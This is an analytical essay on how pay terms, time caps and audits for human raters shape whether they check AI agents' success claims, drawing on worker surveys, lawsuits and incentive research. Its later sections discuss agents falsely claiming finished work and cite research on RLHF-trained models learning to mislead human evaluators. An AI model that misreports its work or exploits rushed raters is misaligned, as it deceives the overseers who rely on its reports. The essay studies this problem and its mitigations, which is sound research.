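Tracking software could also discourage checking. Insightful showed Chris a prompt asking whether he was working if he hadn't typed for a few minutes, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classified as unproductive. Raters may type very little for long stretches while reading a 200-step log. If a vendor used the same settings for people who rate agents, the software could flag a rater as idle for checking the log carefully, but not for writing a fluent justification based on the final report. None of the workers describes this happening with agent logs, but it would be easy to test for before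 setting up such a job.

### Demands for accuracy

Vendors also demand accuracy. Emmet Fraizer reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) that GlobalLogic expected its content moderators to be 97% accurate, and a GlobalLogic worker in Texas gave AWU-CWA and TechEquity the same figure. Telus scores its raters every week using quality-control tasks. If a vendor measures accuracy against the truth, and raters know it, an accuracy requirement could make careful checking worthwhile even under a tight timer.

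But the workers' descriptions raise doubts about what the vendors are measuring. At GlobalLogic, other raters judged the same cases, and those who disagreed had to meet and settle on an answer. One worker told Bansal that the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Even without bullying, this procedure rewards agreement. Two raters who both trusted an agent's false report would never have to meet, and the rater most likely to end up in a meeting is the one who opened the log and found a problem.

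Many raters also don't know what their employer is measuring. In the survey, 14% found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, 50% somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Of the respondents, 31% had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. Some never learned why. A former Outlier worker who wanted to appeal a bad score said managers called it a numbers game and recommended doing more tasks to raise the average.

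Raters who don't have enough time can sometimes decline a task instead of guessing. More than 60% escalated or skipped tasks at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping helps because a skipped task adds no wrong approval to the data. Bansal, citing TechCrunch, reports that in December 2024 Google stopped letting contractors working on Gemini skip prompts because they lacked the expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note. With an agent run, a rater who can't follow the code could still judge the final report, and whoever uses the rating would have to notice the note to know it was partial.

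### How widespread the pressure is

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey is the only one of these sources with figures on time limits. It found that 69% of respondents had to meet average estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. That is more than a third of the whole sample, or at least about 55 people. The median wage was $15 an hour.

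These percentages describe the people who answered the survey, not all US data workers. The organizers piloted the survey with members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it through social media and worker networks. They did not draw a random sample, and the response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the link. People with complaints probably had more reason to respond than people who were content. Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing work may also have kept some unhappy workers from responding, but the survey seems more likely to overstate the problems than to understate them.

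The union also had a stake in the results because it was organizing raters at GlobalLogic at the time. In its press release, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented the findings as a matter for policymakers. The write-up is also a bit careless with figures, for example calling 31% "nearly a quarter" and giving the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

The survey's respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The 45% who were part-time employees had a median wage of $14.60, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. A software engineer who judges coding agents for Mercor would have little in common with most of this sample. The survey is good evidence that too-short time estimates affect people at more than one company, but it doesn't reliably measure how common they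 are anywhere.

### Vendors' replies and satisfied raters

In October 2026, the privacy group noyb accused Scale AI of illegally monitoring Outlier's freelancers, who number more than 900,000. Scale called the accusations unfounded. The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers* reports that, according to Scale, contributors know their pay rate before they accept a task, and rates reflect skills, project details and location. Scale also says that a separate tool records time and screen activity on certain projects, and that contributors opt in and switch it on themselves.

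Knowing the rate in advance protects raters, but it doesn't ensure that they have enough paid time. A rater can know that a task pays $20 an hour for up to thirty minutes but have no idea whether thirty minutes will be enough until they open the log. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier about the accusations of wage theft, the company replied but didn't answer the specific questions.

Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. In response to Fowler's essay, Mercor also said that it tries to give workers as much notice of changes as possible (quoted in Longreads, 2026). Both statements respond to complaints about unstable work, and neither addresses target times. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired Fowler for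 a total of seven projects and dropped her from all of them.

GlobalLogic declined to comment to either Bansal or Fraizer. Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, was the employer and therefore responsible for working conditions. It told Bansal that the ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If that's right, a careless rating at GlobalLogic would distort Google's measurements of Gemini without directly rewarding Gemini for a false answer. But Ricardo Levario, one of GlobalLogic's first 25 super raters, told Fraizer that he also rewrote AI responses and drafted instructions that Google used for training.

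Many raters like parts of this work, and some like nearly all of it. Respondents to the union's own survey valued the remote work and flexible hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. It can be one of the few jobs available to people with disabilities or caring responsibilities. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. "Katya", who was later miserable on other Mercor projects, enjoyed her first one. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria, spent several hours on each task and found the pay very good.

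Her project resembled what a vendor would want for agent ratings: skilled people, a lot of time per task and decent pay. It ended two days after she joined. When a nearly identical project followed, she had to do harder tasks in the same time for $8 an hour less. Vendors do sometimes offer generous terms, but someone who buys ratings because of those terms would want to know whether they still apply a few months later.

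Raters with high hourly pay face time limits too, and they have more to lose by missing a target. The retail expert and Chris worked for a vendor with a reputation for paying well, and Chris worked for free to stay on his project.

### The Scale AI settlement

The McKinney case is the closest any court has come to examining paid-time caps for AI raters, but it probably won't produce a ruling on them. After mediation, Scale AI, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026, can benefit.

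The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026. Infobae reported that the judge hadn't ruled as of November 17. Lawyers' fees may take up to about $4.2 million of the total, in addition to administrative costs.

King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, treats Scale's willingness to pay as a sign that it would have struggled to win, though companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The dispute was mainly about whether contributors were employees, who in California are entitled to a minimum wage and overtime. McKinney's claim that Scale docked pay when tasks ran over its estimates was part of that argument. No court has decided whether the claim is true, and the case didn't address whether such terms make ratings worse.

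Other cases are at an earlier stage or ended without a finding. In May 2025, former Scale worker Chloe Agape sued the company over alleged wage theft. Gazetteer SF reports that she filed the day the US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale. In Texas, workers accuse Mercor of setting their rates, watching their screens and deducting hours before paying them. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a similar case about thousands of college students at another company. If one of these cases went to trial, the vendor might have to disclose its time limits and its records of how long tasks took, which would be far better evidence than outsiders have now.

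### People who rate agents

Vendors recruit people to rate AI agents, as Turing's terms show. Turing pays higher piece rates for longer runs, which take more time to check, but two runs of the same length can still take very different amounts of time to check.

None of the workers in these accounts describes approving or rejecting an agent's run. The closest work, described by Dzieza, is what Mercor calls world-building. Lawyers, consultants or bankers play a team at an invented company, such as a mining firm considering data centers. They get email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and write a hundred or more documents. A second team then looks for tasks that a model can't do in this simulated office, and writes detailed grading criteria and ideal answers for them. Workers guess from project names such as Management Consulting World No. 133 that there may be hundreds of these worlds.

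This suggests that time pressure could affect agents even when no person rates their runs. If AI judges use the criteria to grade agents, they will miss whatever a rushed expert left out. For example, the criteria for a report might cover whether it names the main risks, but not whether the agent opened the files it claims to have reviewed. An agent could then get full marks for a false claim, even if the AI judge applied the criteria carefully. Adding a criterion about the log takes time, and an expert whose target has just fallen from five hours to three and a half might well leave it out.

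The chatbot accounts may exaggerate the problem for agents. Judging agent runs may require more expertise, vendors may set longer limits for longer tasks, and a developer that pays experts to examine runs has a strong incentive to get more than a summary of the final report. But a fixed limit would be much tighter for a log than for a chatbot answer. GlobalLogic's 15-minute limit gave raters time to read a 500-word response several times. At 20 seconds a step, a rater could read 45 steps of an agent's log in that time, with none left to open the output.

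## When accepting the claim pays better than checking it

A rater who has time to read the log may still earn less by reading it. Suppose a vendor pays a fixed fee of $6 per run, and more runs are always waiting. Reading the final report and approving the run takes 6 minutes, while checking the run takes 30. A rater who accepts every claim finishes ten runs an hour and earns $60, while one who checks every claim finishes two and earns $12.

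A rater who is paid $6 per run might take 6 minutes to approve a run without checking it, or 30 minutes if they check it. These numbers are invented, though 30 minutes is close to some of the times that researchers have measured. Each check takes 24 extra minutes, in which the rater could have approved four more runs and earned another $24.

### What a check has to save

Spending $24 to check a claim can still make sense if it protects the rater from a large enough penalty. The penalty might be a withheld fee, a lost bonus or the loss of the job. Let π be the share of success claims that are false, let a be the chance that the vendor audits a wrong rating and penalizes the rater for it, and let L be the amount the penalty costs the rater. A rater who accepts every claim then loses an average of a·π·L per run.

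Checking doesn't remove the whole loss, because checks miss things. If a check finds a false claim with probability d, the rater's average loss falls to a·π·(1 − d)·L, so the check saves a·π·d·L. It takes t1 minutes instead of the t0 needed to accept, and each extra minute is worth v to the rater. Checking therefore pays if

a·π·d·L > v·(t1 − t0)

With the $6 fee, a minute of quick approvals earns $1, so v is $1. Suppose 30% of success claims are false, a check finds 80% of those, and the vendor catches and penalizes 5% of wrong ratings. A check then prevents a penalty with probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.012, or about once in 83 runs. At $24 per check, checking pays only if being caught costs the rater more than $2,000, or 333 fees.

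If the vendor only withholds the fee for a wrong rating, each check saves the rater about 7 cents. Even if the vendor audited every rating, the penalty would have to exceed $100 for checking to pay better than accepting the claim.

The same reasoning gives the lowest audit rate at which checking pays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive it for students who grade each other's essays while teaching assistants spot-check some of the grades. The minimum rate is the cost of careful work divided by the extra reward that careful work earns when a spot check happens. In this example, that is $24 / (0.24 × L), so a vendor with a penalty L of $500 would have to audit 20% of ratings.

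The condition also gets harder to meet as agents become more honest. If only 1% of success claims are false, the penalty has to exceed $60,000. Raters who skip the check avoid wasting a lot of time on hundreds of true claims. But they will also accept the few false ones, and a developer may care about those far more than the rater does.

### Short checks and long logs

Raters can also check only part of a run, which can be worth doing when a full check isn't. The five-file search of the billing-service log took about three minutes and exposed the false claim 91% of the time. If such checks worked as well on every false claim, the penalty would need to exceed only about $220 to make checking worthwhile, but raters can't tell from a log search whether an analysis is correct.

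The first minutes of a check may also be the most useful. In a test from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts with planted errors and could look up lines of a company's financial statement one at a time. With one lookup, the model caught about a third of the errors, roughly twice as many as with a random lookup. With nine, it caught all of them. Human reviewers, who were not tested, may be worse at guessing where to look first.

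Raters are most likely to leave long runs unchecked. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) models workers whose cost of effort varies from task to task, and shows that each worker makes the effort only when the cost is below a threshold. With a $500 penalty and the other numbers unchanged, the rater's threshold is $6, or six extra minutes, which is enough to read 18 steps of a log at 20 seconds a step.

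Agents fail more often on long runs, which makes checking those runs more worthwhile. But even if 90% of claims were false instead of 30%, the threshold would only triple to 18 minutes, or 54 steps, and a 200-step log takes more than an hour to check.

Raters often can't tell in advance how long a check will take. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty in image labeling, where workers don't know how many faces a picture contains until they have found them. If the fee per picture is fixed, crowded pictures pay less per hour. The researchers expect some workers to skip those pictures, abandon the job or do poor work on them. A rater with a long log can also stop reading and trust the final report.

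### Hourly pay and a stepped cap

Paying raters for the extra minutes a check takes reduces the earnings they lose by checking. Suppose the vendor pays $25 an hour with no cap on paid time. A rater earns $2.50 for accepting a claim in 6 minutes and $12.50 for checking it in 30, but makes $25 an hour either way. Checking doesn't reduce the rater's earnings, so even a tiny penalty for accepting a false claim makes checking pay better.

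Reading a log is still more tiring than skimming a final report. If a rater would give up $2 to avoid it, the penalty has to exceed $167. Under hourly pay, a rater could also leave the timer running for half an hour without reading the log, approve the run based on the final report, and collect the same $12.50.

A target time can discourage checking even when raters are paid by the hour. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that vendors that charge by the hour may still set productivity quotas.

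A stepped cap, like the one Outlier workers described, falls between a piece rate and uncapped hourly pay. Suppose the vendor pays $25 an hour for the first 15 minutes and half that rate until minute 25, but nothing if the rater hasn't finished by then. A rater who skims for 15 minutes earns $6.25. A rater who checks for 24 minutes earns $8.13, which is more for the task but less per hour ($20.31 instead of $25). A rater who checks for 30 minutes earns nothing.

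The table assumes that more runs are waiting and keeps the earlier values of a, π and d.

| Pay terms | Accepting earns | Checking earns | Cost of the check | Penalty needed for checking to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 per run | $6 in 6 minutes | $6 in 30 minutes | $24 | over $2,000 |
| $25 an hour, no cap | $2.50 in 6 minutes | $12.50 in 30 minutes | $0 | any |
| Stepped cap, shorter check | $6.25 in 15 minutes | $8.13 in 24 minutes | $1.88 | over $156 |
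| Stepped cap, longer check | $6.25 in 15 minutes | $0 in 30 minutes | $12.50 | over $1,042 |

Under the stepped cap, a rater who is still reading at minute 24 is better off submitting a verdict than finishing the longer check. If the rater hasn't found a problem in the log by then, the obvious verdict is to approve. A rater may therefore start a check in good faith and still end up relying on the agent's claim.

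### Empty queues and races for tasks

The value of a rater's minute depends on what else the rater could do with it. If the queue is empty and the rater can only switch to other work at $12 an hour, a minute is worth 20 cents instead of $1. Checking a $6 run then costs $4.80, and the penalty needed drops from $2,000 to $400. If the queue is empty and there is no other work, a rater under the stepped cap would choose the 24-minute check even without audits, because it earns $1.88 more than the skim.

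Checking reduces a rater's total earnings when raters compete for shared tasks. Suppose a vendor reserves ten $6 runs for one rater. Checking them all takes five hours instead of one, but the rater earns $60 either way and loses only four hours of free time. If the same runs sit in a shared queue that will be empty within an hour, a rater who checks finishes two and earns $12, while one who doesn't check could finish all ten and earn $60. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stayed up all night to grab tasks.

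This pressure applies mainly to piece rates and capped pay. A rater on uncapped hourly pay is still paid for spending longer on a run, even as other raters take the remaining tasks.

### Fear of losing the job

Removal is probably the largest penalty most vendors can impose, and it could easily cost a rater with a good, steady job more than $2,000. But vendors also remove people for being slow, as Mercor workers described, so checking claims reduces the risk of being removed after an audit while increasing the risk of being removed for slowness.

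If the vendor removes every rater it catches approving a false claim, then with the earlier numbers a check lowers the chance of removal by 1.2 percentage points per run. But if the check makes the rater miss the target time, and each miss carries more than a 1.2% chance of removal, checking makes the job less secure. The job's value doesn't affect this comparison, as long as the rater would lose the same job either way.

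A piece rate can also give raters little reason to keep the job. Suppose there is no target time, and the vendor removes raters the first time it catches them approving a false claim. A rater who accepts everything lasts 67 runs on average and earns $400 in under seven hours. A rater who checks everything lasts 333 runs on average and earns $2,000 in 167 hours. Anyone who can make more than $10 an hour elsewhere earns more by accepting every claim until the vendor removes them, then taking the other work.

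New raters may have particularly little to lose. One Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch they earned roughly $20 to $30 over about three days. The company then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and never paid. The threat of losing a similar sum wouldn't justify a check that costs $24.

### When rejecting a run costs extra

Suppose the rating form requires written reasons only when the rater rejects a run, and writing them takes five minutes. At $1 a minute, reporting a failure costs the rater $5. The rater will find a false claim in 24% of runs, so the average cost of a check rises by $1.20, which hardly affects the decision to check.

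The charge matters more once the rater has found the problem. Rejecting the run now costs $5, while approving it carries a 5% chance of the penalty. If the penalty is below $100, approving pays better, even though the rater knows the claim is false. If one rejection in four also leads to a 20-minute dispute, the average cost of rejecting doubles to $10, and the penalty has to exceed $200 for rejecting to pay better. GlobalLogic's meetings between raters who disagreed are an example of such a dispute.

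Raters can also reject a run without checking it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a similar choice, in which readers can trust a research paper, ignore it or verify it. Verifying is better than trusting only if the cost of verifying is no more than the chance that the paper is wrong multiplied by the damage from believing it. When that cost is high enough, verifying is never the best choice, and readers decide only between trusting and ignoring.

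When 30% of claims are false, approving is the safer guess for a rater who isn't going to check. On very hard tasks, where most claims may be false, rejecting would be safer if approving a false claim and rejecting a true one carried the same penalty. But extra paperwork for rejections could still lead the rater to approve.

### Paying for what the vendor can count

The underlying problem is much older than AI. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. One example is paying teachers according to students' test scores, which could lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Another is a factory that counts output but can't easily judge its quality. In both cases, workers who are paid for the measured part spend less time on the rest.

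They prove a strong version of this for a home-repair contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Without some attention to detail, the job is worth nothing. If there is any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all their effort into speed and the homeowner gets nothing of value. With a fixed wage, the contractor still does as much work as they don't mind doing and is willing to divide it as the homeowner asks. Among the contracts they study, in which pay changes in a straight line with measured performance, the best one therefore has no bonus.

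Rating AI agents fits this well, because the vendor can count finished ratings but often can't see whether the rater checked anything. It is reasonable to assume that unchecked ratings are worthless, even though 70% of blind approvals in the example are correct. The developer already has the agent's final report, so an approval based on that report alone adds no information about the run.

The case for fixed pay is weaker when people work from home. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer who can't measure performance should restrict what workers do with the rest of their time, and that home working should go with stronger performance pay. Vendors' workers are mostly remote, which favors performance pay, but the quality of their work is hard to measure, which favors fixed pay. That may be one reason some vendors combine hourly pay with tracking software.

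Piece rates can work well when bad work is easy to spot. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) studied their introduction at Safelite, an auto-glass company, where output per worker rose by 44% and profits also increased. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) reports that Safelite's workers knew they faced fines for poor workmanship. A badly fitted windshield will probably bring the customer back, but nobody may notice that a rater approved a false final report unless the vendor audits that rating.

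In the $6 example, accepting every claim raises output from two ratings an hour to ten. A vendor that introduced piece rates and counted only ratings would think they had worked far better than they did at Safelite.

### Paying raters to agree

A vendor that can't afford many audits might pay a bonus when two raters give the same verdict. This works poorly if both can see a clue that is easy to spot but has little to do with quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of students who glance at an essay's length or grammar instead of reading it. They prove that, for any general scheme that pays evaluators only according to one another's answers, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting the easy clue than by doing the work.

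An agent's final report could easily serve as that clue, although Gao and colleagues don't discuss AI agents. Every rater of a run sees the same confident text. Two raters who always accept it agree 100% of the time. If both check and each independently misses 20% of false claims, they agree 90% of the time. If only one checks and the other accepts everything, they agree just 76% of the time, so checking lowers that rater's expected bonus.

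Liu and Chen reach a more hopeful result because they assume that workers make independent mistakes. In their model, effort raises a worker's chance of giving the right answer from P_L to P_H. If the requester could verify answers, effort would be worth B × (P_H − P_L), where B is the bonus. When the bonus depends on agreement with one other worker, the value of effort is multiplied by 2q − 1, where q is the other workers' average accuracy. Careless colleagues therefore reduce the reward for effort, but don't eliminate it as long as q is better than chance. Liu and Chen warn that workers could collude on an uninformative answer. Raters of agent runs wouldn't need to collude, because they could all copy the same answer from the agent's final report.

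*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models people who choose between chatbot answers, and assumes that unmonitored annotators will choose at random to save effort. Annotators who rate an agent's run can save as much effort by copying the agent's final report.

Gao and colleagues find that a simpler scheme needs fewer spot checks than one that combines them with an agreement bonus. In the simpler scheme, the organizer pays a constant amount for unchecked answers and rewards accuracy only on items that a trusted evaluator has also looked at. Each rater then has a reason to work carefully whatever the others do.

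Even direct tests of accuracy are limited when people adapt to them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes a company that checks n of an annotator's answers and pays a bonus if those answers pass a statistical test. In ordinary statistics, the chance of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially as n grows. Because annotators choose their effort strategically, the corresponding rate here is only about 1/√(n log n), so adding test items brings improvement much more slowly.

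### Raters who don't fit the model

The inequality assumes that the rater cares only about money and knows all the odds. Many raters also care about accuracy, such as the GlobalLogic worker who worried about the quality of her ratings under a 15-minute limit. The model can include this by adding π·d·m to the benefits of checking, where m is what catching a false claim is worth to the rater personally.

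With the $6 fee and no audits, m would have to exceed $100 per false claim to justify the check. A conscientious rater would give up $48 an hour, which seems a lot to expect for long. With uncapped hourly pay, even slight pride in the work would justify the check, if we ignore the tedium. So the same person might check carefully when paid by the hour and hardly at all when paid a fixed fee.

Raters also have to guess the audit rate. If they believe the vendor catches 20% of wrong ratings when it really catches 5%, a $500 penalty is enough. If they believe it catches 1%, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), whose author reviews agents' changes to a website, argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. It also says that checking must be cheaper than uncritical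 acceptance, which is stricter than necessary because a more expensive check is still worthwhile if it prevents a large enough loss.

Piece-rate pay may itself affect how closely raters think their work is checked. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that workers may take a piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring, since an employer that can count each person's output can perhaps judge its quality too. In their main experiment, temporary workers packing envelopes for a charity made fewer errors on piece rates than on flat pay, contrary to the usual prediction. But the jobs lasted only two days, and the workers had little chance to find out how closely anyone was checking. Raters who stay for months and never hear about their mistakes would probably come to expect less checking.

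Raters have even more trouble learning how often agents make false claims, because someone who accepts every claim never finds out which ones were false. A rater who starts out believing that 5% are false would check only if the penalty exceeded $12,000. With a smaller penalty, the rater would never discover that the true figure is 30%. Checking 20 runs would reveal about five false claims, but with the $6 fee it would cost $480 in lost earnings. In the test described in *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked more as the error rate rose, but it was told the true rate.

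People may also pay less attention to time than the inequality implies. Hettiachchi and colleagues quote an earlier study by Horton and Chilton, who found online workers "clearly sensitive to price but insensitive to variations in the amount of time" a task takes. If raters behave the same way, some will keep checking even when accepting the claim pays more per hour. But a difference between $60 and $12 an hour is hard to miss, especially with a timer on the screen.

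Pay terms can change who does the work even if no rater responds to the incentives. Many people have a reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept for a job. Suppose two raters won't work for less than $15 an hour. At the same piece rate, the one who checks carefully makes $12 an hour and leaves, while the one who accepts every claim makes $60 and stays. Lazear tested the prediction that piece rates attract more able workers. If the vendor counts only finished tasks, they would attract the fastest raters.

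## Whether pay and time limits change what raters catch

Paying raters for accuracy, or giving them more time, is worthwhile only if they then catch more false claims. That depends on whether money makes people try harder, whether more time makes them more accurate, and whether a rater with the time and willingness to check would still be fooled.

No published experiment seems to have varied pay or time limits for people who rate agents' runs. In the closest experiments, people corrected spelling, reviewed figures from company reports, labeled distorted pictures, spotted fake hotel reviews or judged answers about a story. Applying their results to agent logs is an inference, although some of the tasks are quite similar to parts of a rater's job.

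### Bonuses for accuracy

The clearest evidence that pay can make people look harder comes from a proofreading experiment. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find 20 spelling errors planted in an article of 500 to 700 words. The base pay was 50 cents. Some workers could earn a $1 bonus by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, some got the bonus however many errors they found, and the rest got no bonus.

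Workers with the accuracy bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than workers without one. The unconditional bonus had the same effect. The gain was modest, about 6.5% of the planted errors for three times the pay, and both results only just reach statistical significance.

Ho and colleagues suspected that the unconditional bonus helped because workers always treat their pay as depending partly on quality, since a client on Mechanical Turk can reject bad work and refuse to pay for it. To test this, they promised some workers the base pay for finding a single error, and placed the first error near the top of the article. Workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than workers without it when neither group got a bonus, and 1.3 fewer when both got the unconditional bonus. If raters of agent runs think the same way, a vendor that never rejects or comments on a rating effectively gives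 them the same guarantee.

The size of the bonus matters too. In an earlier experiment, other researchers found little effect from 3-cent bonuses on a 30-cent base payment, and Ho and colleagues think the bonus was probably too small. For a rater who earns $6 per run, a bonus of the same proportion would be 60 cents, far less than the $24 that a half-hour check costs in the earlier example.

Bonuses also can't help if trying harder doesn't improve the work. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that bonuses raised quality only on those where people who spent longer also did better. Checking an agent's run involves both kinds of task, because extra effort helps a rater search a log but not check a proof they can't follow. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants spent almost as long on the wrong answers they accepted as on the ones they caught, so a little more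 effort might not have helped, though the sample was small.

### Bonuses when an AI has already answered

Unlike a proofreader, a rater starts with an agent's claim that the work is done and can simply accept it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested bonuses in a situation more like the rater's. The researchers asked 2,784 people to review carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. They controlled which figures were wrong and randomly varied whether participants could earn a bonus for good performance.

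The bonus had no consistent effect, so the proofreading result may not carry over to reviewing AI output. Bonuses could still help, because a larger one might have worked, and because comparing one figure with a table is probably quick enough that many people would do it without one.

In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. A rating form that requires a written explanation only for rejections gives raters a similar incentive to approve. The strongest predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week before the task. Skeptics caught more errors than people who liked automation. A vendor might therefore gain more by choosing different raters than by paying the same ones a bonus.

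Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried paying people specifically for not relying on the AI. Their model of the problem is a relative of the inequality for when a check pays. Let γ be the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of the effort of working it out. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

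P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ / (γ + β)

If avoiding the effort is worth 1p to the person and 6p is at stake, the last term is about 0.17. The person then does better by accepting the AI's answer, even if the AI is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, and either accepted the label or chose one themselves from 16 categories. The first group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p for every right answer, plus another 3p if they had chosen to solve the picture themselves. The third earned 3p for every right answer, plus another 6p for solving the picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Each person could earn at most £1.80 in this part.

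| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's label without trying | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6p for any right answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed what people did but barely changed how often they were right. Holstein and colleagues report both differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary test with 60 people per group to distinguish from chance. The targeted bonus looks better on the pictures where people tend to beat the AI. Accuracy on those rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, although 60 people per group is a small sample for that comparison too.

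One reason for the small gain is that people took the bonus without working out the answer themselves. With the bonus available on every picture, participants chose to solve the picture and then gave the AI's answer at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% in the first group. Some of them will have reached the same answer themselves, especially as this group attempted many more pictures. But several wrote that they had clicked "solve" for the money even when they agreed with the AI. A vendor that paid raters extra for opening the log could expect them to open a lot of logs, but not necessarily to reject many more false claims.

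In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Of these workers, 73.0% said that bonuses make them put in more effort, and 49.3% said the same of higher ordinary pay. Workers who want to earn more have a reason to say this, but their answers fit the proofreading results.

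The survey also provides thin evidence that very high pay makes people rush. Huang and colleagues quote only one worker who said this, and that worker explained that people hurry to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. The shared queue is at least as much a cause of that as high pay.

### Shorter time limits

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) report the experiment that comes closest to testing pay and time together. They had 302 people decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants first judged each review alone, then saw an AI's verdict, then made a final decision. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

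Everyone did eight reviews under each of three sets of terms. Under the first, a right answer earned 50 cents. Under the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under the third, a right answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

The penalty mostly didn't help. One measure was how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI wrongly disagreed. Under the penalty, this fell by 6% when the AI gave only a verdict and by 8% when it also gave a written explanation. People with more to lose were apparently less willing to trust their own judgment. This is a poor guide to what an audit penalty would do, though, because participants had nothing to check the AI's verdict against, whereas a rater with a log can respond to a penalty by reading it.

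The time limit had the stronger effect. It lowered accuracy slightly, and when the AI's advice came with a written explanation, it made people follow good advice less often and bad advice more often.

People took about 30 seconds per review under the other two sets of terms, so a 30-second limit might seem harmless. But with the timer running they took only 20, and Haduong and Smith put the worse results down to rushing. A vendor that sets its time limit at the average time of its current raters could therefore end up with less checking than it had before. (Some reviews also take longer than average, and the limit cuts those short even if nobody rushes.)

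Time pressure may also make people rely more on an AI without noticing. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) examines 560 AI-assisted estimates in pathology, half of them made under time pressure. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (following it completely). Confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5. These are simple averages, and following the AI more is an improvement when the AI is right. But if raters of agent runs react the same way, a vendor couldn't find out that its time limit was too short by asking them how confident they are.

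Checking how often raters agree would not show whether a time limit had made their work worse. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between annotators, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. A vendor that halved its time limit might see agreement go up and conclude that quality had improved. The review also cites research in which long sessions without breaks tired people and made their answers more erratic, so more time helps only up to a point.

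Giving raters more time doesn't guarantee that they spend it on the task. Some clients on Mechanical Turk set a minimum time per task to stop workers from rushing. Workers told Huang and colleagues that they often wait, or do something else, until the minimum has passed.

### Three minutes, and a bonus for being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of people being fooled even though they had a reason to be accurate. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models are small and old by today's standards, but few other studies have measured how often people accept wrong answers before and after a model is trained for approval.

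In the question task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw a long passage, a question about it and two possible answers. A model picked one answer and argued for it. The person had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct. They could write test cases and run the code, and they earned up to $9 for a correct decision.

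Wen and colleagues then trained the models in three setups, two for answering questions and one for programming, each with an automatic score in place of human approval. One question-answering setup used a reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about these passages. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming setup, a program got credit for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly rely on a few simple tests.

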